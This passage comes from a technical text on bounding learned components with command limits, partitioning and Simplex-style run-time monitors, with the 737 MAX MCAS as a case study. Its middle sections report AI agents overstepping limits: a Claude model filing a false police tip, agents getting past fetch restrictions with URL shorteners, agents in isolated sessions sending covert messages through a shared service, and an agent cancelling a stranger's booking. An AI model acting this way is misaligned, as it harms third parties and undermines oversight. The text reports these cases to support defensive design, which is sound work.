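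Several tasks only need scores that rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest sending hard questions to a stronger model or to a person, and Kladny and colleagues suggest flagging cases for review in a clinic. If a hospital has time to give 100 of 1,000 images a second reading, choosing the 100 with the lowest scores will usually catch more mistakes than choosing at random. If the ranking is worthless, the hospital is about as well off as with a random choice, but it can do worse if the model is confidently wrong about a whole class of images, as DenseNet-121 was about healthy lungs that matched its pattern. Spending part of the reading time on a random sample of the high-scoring images is a sensible precaution. It also lets the hospital estimate how often a high score is wrong under current conditions, a rate that distribution shift changes.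 The second readings only help if the remaining images get at least as much attention as before, and a doctor who sees a score of 90% may well look less closely.

The other sound use of a confidence score is to trigger caution. A low score can make the car slow down, make an agent ask for confirmation, or hand a case to a person. A score that is too low causes needless delay or interruption. A car that brakes for shadows can cause a collision behind it, and a filter that releases only a fifth of the answers may not be worth running. But designers can measure these problems in ordinary testing, because false alarms are frequent.

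A low score can be a reason for the car to slow down, but a high score should never be its only reason to go faster. Making the system less careful when the score is high is dangerous because the harm then comes from confident errors, which are the errors a score is worst at indicating. These errors are too rare for tests to measure their rate, they cluster in conditions that are obscured in an average, and they can become more common when the data change. For the same reason, an assurance case should not treat a score of 0.999 as a failure rate of one in 1,000. It can use the error rate measured among high-scoring outputs, separately for each part of the operating domain, and only down to the level that the number of cases supports.

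## Limiting what the learned component can do

If a high score cannot justify an action, designers can instead restrict what the component's actions can do. The assurance case then rests mainly on the limit, as it does for the unmanned aircraft in its block of airspace. The limit is usually a small piece of conventional engineering.

### Four levels of authority

Designers can grant a learned component authority in roughly four steps.

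| Level | What the component does | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Shows a finding to a person, who decides and acts | A bad decision, if the person believes the advice |
| Proposal needing approval | Prepares an action, which goes ahead only when a person or another part agrees | A harmful action, if the approver misses the mistake |
| Action within limits | Acts at once, inside bounds that another part enforces | Any harm that the permitted actions can do, alone or in series |
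| Full control | Acts at once with everything the system can do | Any harm that the system is physically able to do |

Software that reads chest X-rays could work at any of these levels. It could mark a suspicious area for a doctor, or draft a scan order for the doctor to sign. If allowed to act within limits, it might reorder the queue of images waiting for a doctor. Its worst error would then be a delay, which the hospital can cap by having a doctor read every image within a day. With full control, it would decide which images doctors never read.

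In practice the levels overlap, because a doctor who always follows the software's advice has given it more authority than the table suggests. Human approval reduces the number of harmful errors but doesn't make the worst one less severe. If 1% of 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and the approver catches nine in ten of those, one wrong action a day still goes ahead, and a tired approver will catch fewer.

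Harm can also come from inaction. When a car's pedestrian detector reports nothing, the car keeps going, so designers have to treat the absence of a detection as a command to continue and limit what the car may do in response.

### Bounds on commands

The simplest limits apply to the size, rate and duration of a command. For example, a learned component might steer a car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.8 m on each side when the car is centred. A constant sideways acceleration a moves the car ½at² in time t. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a wrong command and take over, a command of 3 m/s² moves the car 3.4 m, into the next lane. If commands are limited to 0.5 m/s², the car moves at most 0.56 m and is still in its lane when the driver takes over.

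A rate limit restricts how fast the command can change. If the acceleration can grow by at most 0.3 m/s² each second, the car moves only 0.17 m in the same time. A duration limit makes a command expire unless something renews it, which protects against a component that freezes while the wheel is turned.

A command's effect continues after the command ends, however. After 1.5 seconds at 0.5 m/s², the car is drifting sideways at 0.75 m/s and will cross the line about a third of a second later unless the driver corrects its course. Designers therefore have to work out the worst state that the permitted commands can produce and leave enough room to recover from it.

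### Small commands that add up

A limit on each command gives little protection if the component can repeat the command. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates this problem, although it was conventional software with no learned part.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. According to the FAA's (2022) review, Boeing added MCAS to restore the required feel. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

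The authority of MCAS grew during development. According to *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*, a summary of findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed larger movements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA and other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS or identified how they might add to the crew's workload.

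Boeing's case for tolerating an erroneous activation relied on pilots correcting it. The review's reasoning, as Bellamy (2019) quotes it, was that the stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second and pilots would respond within four seconds. By then it would have moved only a little over one degree, which they could easily overcome. The reviewers found no studies to support the official guidance on reaction times. Boeing also concluded that several erroneous activations were no worse than one. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a post on an engineer's blog, explains that Boeing expected pilots to trim the airplane back after each activation, so the next would start from the same place.

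In the two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a single sensor reported a falsely high angle of attack. Each time a pilot corrected the stabilizer with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. If a crew stopped each activation after four seconds, at about 1.1 degrees, but trimmed back only half a degree, each cycle would add almost 0.6 degrees. After five cycles the stabilizer would be 2.9 degrees out of place, although no single movement had exceeded the one that Boeing considered manageable. The FAA found that repeated commands moved the stabilizer so far out of position that the crews could not counter it with the elevator, the hinged surface they move with the control column.

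Boeing's revised software allows MCAS to activate once per high-angle event. MCAS cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value, and the pilot's switch no longer resets it. The software also stops MCAS at a stabilizer position that leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the airplane. This limit applies to the stabilizer's position instead of to each movement, so it holds no matter how many commands arrive. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

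Software agents need the same kind of limit. A cap of $100 per purchase still allows a thousand purchases in an afternoon, so an agent that buys things also needs a cap on its total spending. The running total must not reset when the agent restarts or when a person clears an error message, or the cap will fail the way MCAS did. MCAS also suggests that designers should redo the hazard analysis whenever they expand a component's authority, such as by giving an agent a new tool.

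### Places, speeds and conditions

Other limits restrict where and when a component may act. A geofence, for example, keeps an unmanned aircraft inside its block of airspace. It is a boundary stored as coordinates, which conventional software compares with the aircraft's position. The software has to intervene well before the edge. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s covers 40 m if the system takes two seconds to respond. If it then turns with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the radius of the turn is v²/a, or 100 m. The line that triggers the turn must therefore lie at least 140 m inside the boundary, with an extra allowance for wind and position errors. In a block 300 m across, that leaves a strip at most 20 m wide in which the learned component can fly the aircraft freely.

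A speed cap works similarly. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 m from 30 km/h. If the car's radar reliably detects obstacles only within 15 m, a cap of 30 km/h lets the car stop for any obstacle the radar detects, even if the learned detector misses it. The cap should therefore depend on what the simple sensors can detect, since they have to work when the learned component fails.

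A narrow operating domain also removes conditions in which the component does badly. The detector in the earlier example made more than half of its high-scoring errors at night. A company that runs the car only in daylight avoids those errors and can collect test data that more closely match the car's real conditions.

Some of these restrictions are easy to enforce. A clock can keep the car off the road at night, and satellite positioning can keep it on an approved route. Fog and roadworks are harder, because the car has to perceive them, and a detector trained in clear weather may not recognise fog. A car already on the road when fog comes down also needs a safe way to leave its operating domain.

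### What a software agent can touch

A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Designers limit it through the harness, which Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety* as the part that controls an agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections.

One common limit is read-only access, which prevents an agent from changing the records it reads. The agent's errors can still do harm. For example, if it can read private mail and open any web address, it can leak the mail by including the text in an address it opens.

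Designers can also limit a learned component by listing the permitted actions and refusing everything else, or by listing the forbidden actions and allowing everything else. The second approach requires someone to think of every harmful action in advance.

An incident in July 2026 shows how such a list can fail. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case along with other unintended actions by Claude models. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*,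 the instructions barred the model from signing in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions."

Each prohibition was sensible, but none covered the tip form. A list of permitted actions, such as opening and reading pages, would have excluded the form without anyone having to anticipate murder tips. A fixed list of test sites would probably have excluded it too, whereas choosing pages at random left the agent's operating domain almost unbounded.

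An explicit prohibition might not have been enough either. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step. As with thresholds for abstaining, code outside the model should enforce the rule, in this case through a browser tool that cannot send forms.

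The tip did little damage. The police site flagged it as spam, and police staff review tips before passing them to investigators. But a designer cannot rely on another organization's safeguards. The police did not explain why the tip went to spam, and Anthropic discovered the incident only after ten weeks.

### Partitioning

Limits on commands do not help if a fault in the learned component can spread to the parts that enforce them. Partitioning prevents this by keeping the parts from interfering with one another. In a partitioned computer, each program has its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so a learned component that crashes or runs too long cannot corrupt or delay the limiter. Wiring also needs separation. During its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA evaluated a breach of its wire separation rules, and Boeing responded by moving wires apart or routing new ones in several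 areas of the stabilizer's trim system.

Shared resources are usually the weak point in isolating agents. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 test in which OpenAI ran agents in separate sessions, isolated from the internet. All the sessions installed software through one package service, and the agents found that they could leave notes there for agents in other sessions. After heavy use broke the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and the agents then wrote messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The service also had limited internet access for downloads, which the agents exploited to reach other sites.

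The sessions were designed to be separate, but they shared one service, and the partition was only as strong as that service. Designers should therefore list everything two partitions share, including storage, networks, clocks and power supplies. They should also test the separation from inside a partition. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests because a configuration error had left the test machines online. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machines before each run would have exposed the error.

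### No way round the limit

A limit works only if every command to an actuator or an outside system passes through it. Lu and Bengio give an example of a limit that was bypassed. An Australian man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The gym's booking screens did not offer the operation the agent needed, but the agent found the underlying programming interface, which did not check whether it had permission to cancel other people's reservations. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue and could not restore their place when the man asked it to.

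Anthropic reported that Claude had similarly used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. These services create short links that redirect to the original address. A tool that checks the address it receives but not the redirects it follows leaves this sort of gap.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for finding such routes on paper. The analyst chooses one concrete action and asks which parties could together cause it. Components that share an administrator, keys or an update system count as a single party, even if they run on separate machines. The analyst then lists every way to cause the action, including software updates, credential recovery, maintenance modes and overrides, along with the parties each one requires. Finally, the analyst removes any group that contains a smaller group able to cause the action, which leaves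 the minimal coalitions.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a device that signs digital documents. One party prepares the signing commands. Another controls the boundary that accepts or refuses the commands, and also does the signing. The design presents this boundary as the final check, but an administrator can bypass it by installing maintenance firmware and signing through that. The minimal coalitions that can produce a signature are therefore {command, boundary} and {administrator}.

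Even a boundary that covers every route can fail if the component it restrains can change the boundary's rules, supply all the inputs needed to approve an action, or switch the boundary off. For example, an agent could get past the boundary if it can edit its own list of permitted sites or write the approval record that a payment service reads.

Under this method, a component has authority over an action if it can bring about that action by itself. Claude had authority over submitting the tip, but not over getting the false tip to a detective, because the spam filter and a member of the police staff also had to let it through.

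The method suits learned components because it depends on what a party can do, regardless of how likely the party is to do it, so it needs no error rate. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot discover an interface that the analyst has left out, and an analyst might miss one like the gym's unprotected interface. They work for Havenlon, a security company whose protocol is one of their test cases. In their model of the protocol, the ordinary route needs five parties, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three. They leave open whether deployed products have further routes.

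### What tight limits cost

Every limit also blocks some useful actions. The steering limit of 0.5 m/s² kept the car in its lane after a wrong command for as long as the driver needed to react, but it would stop the car from avoiding a child who steps out 22 m ahead. At 50 km/h the car cannot stop in that distance. Swerving 1.5 m at 3 m/s² takes one second, so if the car takes half a second to respond, it could steer around the child within 21 m. Under the 0.5 m/s² limit it would need 41 m.

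Whether the limit should allow hard swerves depends on how often they are needed and how often the component demands them wrongly. Suppose that only a hard swerve can prevent a collision once in 100,000 hours, and that the component wrongly demands one once in 1,000 hours, with one such error in ten ending in a collision. Allowing hard swerves would then cause ten collisions for each one it prevented. If the collisions were equally serious, allowing and forbidding hard swerves would be equally safe only if the component made a tenth as many errors, or one wrong swerve in 10,000 hours. A test fleet can measure that rate, unlike a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

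Some designs give a component more freedom in the cautious direction, for example by letting it brake harder than it can accelerate. The cautious direction is not always safe, though. Pushing the nose down normally moves an airplane away from a stall, but that is what MCAS did in both crashes. The revised MCAS does not act when its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If it therefore fails to act when it should, the control column may feel lighter than the rules require. This is a small drawback, because the airplane does not normally fly in the conditions where MCAS is needed.

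The drawback of such limits is more visible for software agents, since an agent that cannot submit forms cannot book a table or file a tax return. Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the false tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for all internal evaluations. Those tests should no longer disturb real websites, but Anthropic will learn less from them about how its models behave on the live web.

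A compromise is to let the agent take reversible actions freely and hold irreversible ones for approval. If an agent takes 40 steps to arrange a trip and only the payment and the final booking are hard to undo, a person has to approve two steps instead of 40. But designers often cannot tell which actions on someone else's system can be undone, as the cancelled gym place showed, so they should hold an action for approval unless they know it is reversible.

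## Run-time monitoring with a verified fallback

A fixed limit applies even when the learned component is right, as when the steering limit stops the car from swerving around a child. A monitor can adjust the restriction to the situation, giving the component wide authority while the system is far from danger and withdrawing it as danger approaches. Run-time assurance refers to designs in which a monitor and a verified fallback keep a system safe while an unverified component performs the main task. Most derive from an architecture called Simplex.

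### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues introduced Simplex in the 1990s as a way to try out new control software on safety-critical systems. Sha (2001) described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Many engineers at the time believed that writing several different versions of a program would make it robust, but Sha questioned this. Simplex uses two versions with different roles, a complex one that performs well and one simple enough to verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of the simple version and gains the features of the complex one.

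A Simplex system repeats a short cycle many times a second. In the self-driving car it could run like this:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system, here the car's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead.
2. The learned controller computes a command, such as a steering angle and an acceleration.
3. The monitor works out from the measured state whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if it took over now.
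4. If it could, the switch sends the learned controller's command to the wheels and brakes. If not, the switch disconnects the learned controller and sends the fallback's command, which is to brake.
5. While the fallback is in charge, the monitor keeps checking, and it hands control back once the car is well away from danger.

The threshold for returning control to the learned controller has to be stricter than the threshold for the fallback to take over. If they were equal, the fallback would bring the system just inside the threshold, the learned controller would push it out again, and control could pass back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Some designs also wait for a person to confirm before the learned controller resumes.

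The safety argument assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. While the learned controller is in charge, the monitor switches to the fallback before the system leaves the set of such states. The fallback then keeps the system safe by design, and control returns to the learned controller only in a state from which the fallback could take over again. The argument does not depend on what the learned controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the argument, as with the unmanned aircraft in its block of airspace. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, still want some confidence in the controller itself, and see run-time assurance as an addition to that confidence.

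The fallback can be simple because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to maintain or regain safety. For example, a fallback that stops the car doesn't have to navigate to the destination, as the learned controller does.

### The parts in the aviation standard

For unmanned aircraft, the main reference is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM International and usually cited as F3269-21. It covers aircraft with "complex functions", meaning functions not developed by the accepted aerospace methods, and gives machine learning as an example.

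| Simplex | Name in F3269-21 | Job | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Complex Function | Does the work, without assurance | Network that steers and sets the speed |
| (no separate part) | Input Manager | Validates sensor data before the other parts use them | Compares radar and lidar distances |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who is in control | Checks whether the car can still stop |
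| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on the command of the selected source only | Connects one controller to the brakes and steering |
| Fallback | Recovery Function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Brakes |

The last four parts in the table all need assurance. The system may have several Recovery Functions, and a person may act as either the Complex Function or a Recovery Function.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains how much assurance the monitor, switch and fallback need. They must meet the level that the complex function would have needed without them. So if an error by the learned controller could crash the aircraft, all three need the highest level, just as conventional flight software would. The required level stays the same, but it applies to parts that engineers know how to verify.

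Under the same paper's coverage rule, wherever the complex function operates, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation there. The learned component can therefore operate only where both are available, however well it performs elsewhere.

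### Where to set the trigger

The monitor's timing depends on three nested sets of states. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) defines them for a mobile phone network, but they apply to any Simplex system.

- The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule. The car is in it as long as it isn't touching anything.
- The recoverable set contains the safe states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set.
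- The trigger set contains the recoverable states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

Terms for these sets vary. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that satisfy the safety constraints the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for states from which the system will keep satisfying them. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the constraints but is certain to hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set but not the safe set.

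For a car at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle, with a fallback that brakes at b, the three sets are

- safe: d > 0
- recoverable: d ≥ v²/(2b)
- trigger: d ≥ v²/(2b) + v × t

where t is the longest time that can pass between the car leaving the trigger set and the brakes taking hold.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s². Braking alone takes 33.3 m. If the brakes need 0.5 s to take hold after the monitor trips, the car covers another 10 m, so stopping takes 43.3 m. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the car may cross the trigger distance just after one check and travel 2 m before the next, so the trigger distance has to be 45.3 m.

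A trigger at 30 m is too late to prevent a collision, even though the car is then nowhere near contact. The car travels 10 m before the brakes take hold, and over the remaining 20 m it slows only to √(20² − 2 × 6 × 20), or about 12.6 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at 45 km/h. A monitor that waited for the edge of the safe set would trip at the moment of impact. Al-Eryani describes confusing the safe set with the recoverable set as a common error in applied run-time assurance.

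Sometimes every safe state is also recoverable. For example, if a tank's drain can always empty it faster than the inlet fills it, the fallback can hold the level even at the limit. The trigger still has to be set below the limit, because the drain takes time to open.

These distances assume that the car holds its speed until the brakes act, but a faulty controller might accelerate instead. At 3 m/s² over the full 0.6 s, the car would reach 21.8 m/s and need 52.1 m to stop. If a limiter capped acceleration at 1 m/s², the car would need 47.5 m. Limits on commands therefore complement run-time monitoring, because the monitor can act later when the component can do less harm during the delay.

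One line of algebra gives the recoverable set for a braking car, but most machines take more work. Engineers can prove that a certain region lies inside the true recoverable set, which is safe but may make the region much too small. Or they can use reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach in the next moments, and check that the fallback could handle each one. This happens during operation and has to finish within the monitor's cycle. Both approaches rely on an accurate model of the machine. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², for example, the trigger at 45.3 m would be too late and the car would hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

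### Watching the state or the output

Nagarajan and colleagues describe two versions of the monitor, one that watches the state of the whole system and one that watches the learned component directly.

A monitor that checks the car's state can work without a definition of a good output. It responds in the same way to a wrong label, a crashed program or a cyberattack that brings the car too close to an obstacle, and it doesn't respond to errors that create no danger. The disadvantage is delay, because the monitor can't react until an error has affected the car's motion.

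Monitoring the output can be faster, and it can catch a command that is out of range, changes abruptly or never arrives. But few commands are wrong in every situation. Full braking is correct when a child is in the road but dangerous on a clear motorway with a truck behind, so judging a command usually still requires information about the situation. A low confidence score or an alarm for unfamiliar inputs can also justify a takeover, but a high score or the absence of an alarm should not prevent one.

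A third possibility combines the two. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would produce and trips if that state isn't recoverable. Some actions, such as an agent sending an email, have to be checked beforehand because they can lead in one step from a state where nothing has gone wrong to one that nobody can undo.

### Changing the command instead of switching

Simplex transfers control completely or not at all. Two related designs are always in the loop and change only unsafe commands.

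The first uses a barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the car, ignoring delays, h = d − v²/(2b). Instead of waiting for h to reach zero, the design limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

Here γ is a positive number that the designer picks. Under this rule h can at most decay exponentially, so it never crosses zero. For the car, the rule turns into a ceiling on acceleration:

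acceleration ≤ b × (γ × h/v − 1)

With b = 6 m/s², γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the ceiling works out as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 113.3 m | 80 m | +6 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

At each step, a filter sends the permitted command closest to the learned controller's output. At 53.3 m, it replaces a command to speed up with braking at 3 m/s² and passes a command to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. The Simplex monitor in the earlier example would not intervene until 45 m, where it would apply full braking. A larger γ makes the filter behave more like Simplex, with later and harsher interventions.

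Hobbs and colleagues credit such filters with smooth, minimally invasive corrections, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object that they solve an optimisation problem during operation and introduce chattering. They also criticise Simplex because the learned controller can only use the region that engineers have certified for the fallback, so a cautious estimate of that region makes the monitor intervene early. Their design for mobile robots gives the learned controller more room by switching among several verified fallbacks with different regions as conditions change.

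A filter also needs a good model of how every command changes the state at every moment. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this for robots working near their physical limits. The designers certify only the recovery manoeuvre, so they need an accurate model only of that manoeuvre. The deployed controller runs unfiltered as long as a certified switch to recovery is still possible.

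The second design, shielding, suits systems with discrete states and a list of possible actions. For example, a warehouse robot might lose one unit of charge with every step, even when it waits, and must never run flat away from its charger. Before deployment, a program marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. It then marks every state from which all possible actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger.

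During operation, the shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state. If the robot has ten units of charge and is nine steps from the charger, it may move towards the charger or wait, but not move away. If the learned controller picks a blocked action, the shield substitutes a permitted one. Researchers also use shields while a controller is still learning by trial and error, so that it can explore without causing accidents. The calculation is exact, but only for the states and actions in the model. A warehouse grid may have thousands of states, which a computer can check one by one, but a city street has far too many to check this way.

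### Experiments with a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two working systems around neural networks that they treated as untrustworthy. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) kept the network apart from the monitor and the fallback.

The first system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally. A small neural network with 769 parameters kept the pole balanced upright in normal operation, and a conventional linear controller was the fallback. The team estimated the region from which the fallback could recover and expressed the pendulum's position in it as a single number, the instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region.

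The monitor ran every 2 ms and switched to the fallback when the index reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, this required the deviation to shrink to about a third of the level that triggered the fallback. When the experimenters pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. This mattered because the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.98 ms, almost the full 4 ms period of the control loop.

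The trigger sat right at the edge of the estimated region, but there was still a safety margin because the estimate was smaller than the real region. The team varied the model's parameters by 5%, sampled points along the edge and found none from which the fallback failed. They acknowledge that a sound design should predict the next state, since one bad command could in principle throw the pendulum out of the real region between checks. They left the prediction out to save computing time, and the problem never arose in their tests.

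The second system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along about 20 m of laboratory corridor with two turns. Its network steered by lidar, and a camera was used to detect the QR code that marked the end. The monitor used only lidar distances, which are precise and can be processed by conventional software. It divided the space around the rover into three zones. In the outer two, the fallback capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could continue.

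The team first sent the rover straight at a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the speeds the network requested. The rover began to weave because the network had never trained at such speeds, but the zones slowed it whenever it neared the walls. It reached the end without an emergency stop.

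These results show that the parts can work together on real hardware, but they give little idea of how often the design would fail, because the team reports a handful of runs and no failure rate. At its normal speed the network never commands more than 1 m/s, so the outer two zones had no effect outside the attack and the test at the wall. The team also set the side thresholds tighter than the front ones, because cautious thresholds would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

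In 2020, a group led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace applied the first edition of the ASTM standard to a neural network that uses camera images to guide a taxiing airplane. The run-time monitors kept the system safe even when the network was defective.

### Guarding a human pilot

This design has been in service longest in systems where the unverified controller is a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected F-16 fighter pilots since 2014. It monitors the aircraft's flight path, and if a crash into the ground is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. ASTM's standard uses a ground collision avoidance system of this kind as a worked example.

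Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio and the cockpit issued spoken warnings, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving about a dozen pilots.

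The saves are strong evidence that the structure works in service, because most of these aircraft would have crashed without the system. But ground collision is a hazard unusually well suited to this structure. The ground doesn't move, a stored map can describe it, and the sky above is almost always empty, so pulling up is nearly always a good fallback. A car among pedestrians has none of these advantages. A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and takeovers that the pilot didn't need.

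### Giving the component time to recover

A monitor can also act too soon. If a spacecraft thruster fails and the learned controller needs several seconds to adapt, a monitor that switches permanently to the fallback at the first sign of trouble gives the controller no chance to recover. In simulations reported in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026), the learned controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction, but a shield that latched into a holding mode could suppress the controller.

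Shojaei's solution is a recovery deadline based on conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the designer records how long the controller took to recover from, say, 99 simulated faults, and sets the deadline at the 95th shortest time. If a new fault is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the controller will recover before the deadline with at least 95% probability. A controller that hasn't recovered by then has probably failed, and the fallback takes over. In Shojaei's tests, such a deadline, combined with a rule that allows for the controller's adaptation, kept the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught the cases in which it didn't recover.

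The conformal guarantee limits how often the monitor interrupts a controller that would have succeeded, but not the danger during the wait. The designer also has to show that the system stays in the recoverable set until the deadline, which is plausible for a spacecraft drifting in empty space but not for a car 45 m from an obstacle. The guarantee also depends on the new faults resembling the simulated ones. Shojaei's controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time from faults outside the range it had trained on, even after retraining.

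### Where the design breaks

The most basic limitation of run-time assurance is that some tasks have no verified fallback. No simple program can read a chest X-ray, so the only fallback is a doctor. Often the fallback just ends the task. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo aircraft project at the German Aerospace Center in which leaving the permitted area terminates the flight. That is acceptable because the route avoids populated places. An airliner has no comparable option, and even a car may stop somewhere dangerous.

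The fallback also needs enough authority to undo what the learned controller has done. Al-Eryani formally requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were the fallback and lacked that authority.

The design also fails when the monitor's measurements are wrong. The usual proofs assume that the monitor knows the true state, or at least that its errors are random. Al-Eryani studied a mobile network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell and the monitor relies partly on reports from users' handsets. Someone who controls enough handsets can manipulate those reports and introduce errors that are not random.

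An attacker who controls two of the four measurements that bear on a question can make them agree with a harmless state while the other two point to a dangerous one. The monitor cannot tell which pair is false, and better software doesn't help, because the measurements would be the same whichever pair was false. To withstand q corrupted channels, the monitor must therefore be able to determine the state after losing any 2q channels. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that settled on the harmless explanation never called the fallback, and the load reached 52.9, where overload began at 1.

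The better response is to consider every state that fits the measurements and switch to the fallback if any of them lies outside the trigger set. In the same attack, this monitor switched at step 13 and the load peaked at 0.58. But the attacker can then force the fallback at will, so the system loses availability instead of safety. A stronger remedy is to add measurements that the attacker can't influence. Adding three such counters inside the network's own equipment raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

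The revised MCAS compares two sensors, so it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is broken. Three sensors would allow a vote. On a city street, the monitor may even need learned perception to detect obstacles, and then one misleading scene can cause errors in both the monitor and the component it checks.

Finally, the monitor may intervene too often. If it checks ten times a second and trips wrongly once in 100,000 checks, the car will brake unnecessarily about every three hours. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove most of these false trips if they are random, but it adds another 0.1 s of delay. At 20 m/s, the trigger distance must then increase by 2 m, which makes the monitor intervene in more harmless situations.

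*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured this trade-off in a driving simulation by varying how many steps ahead the monitor looked. With a look-ahead of one or two steps, the monitor detected problems too late, called the fallback frequently and still failed to keep the trips feasible. Longer look-aheads detected problems earlier but could be more conservative. In runs without injected faults, a look-ahead of four steps, which the researchers judged the best compromise, wrongly rejected 8% of cases and called the fallback 1.5 times per run on average. A look-ahead of eight steps wrongly rejected only 2% and averaged 0.33 calls. These results are too irregular to support a firm choice, and all the success rates and fallback counts are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

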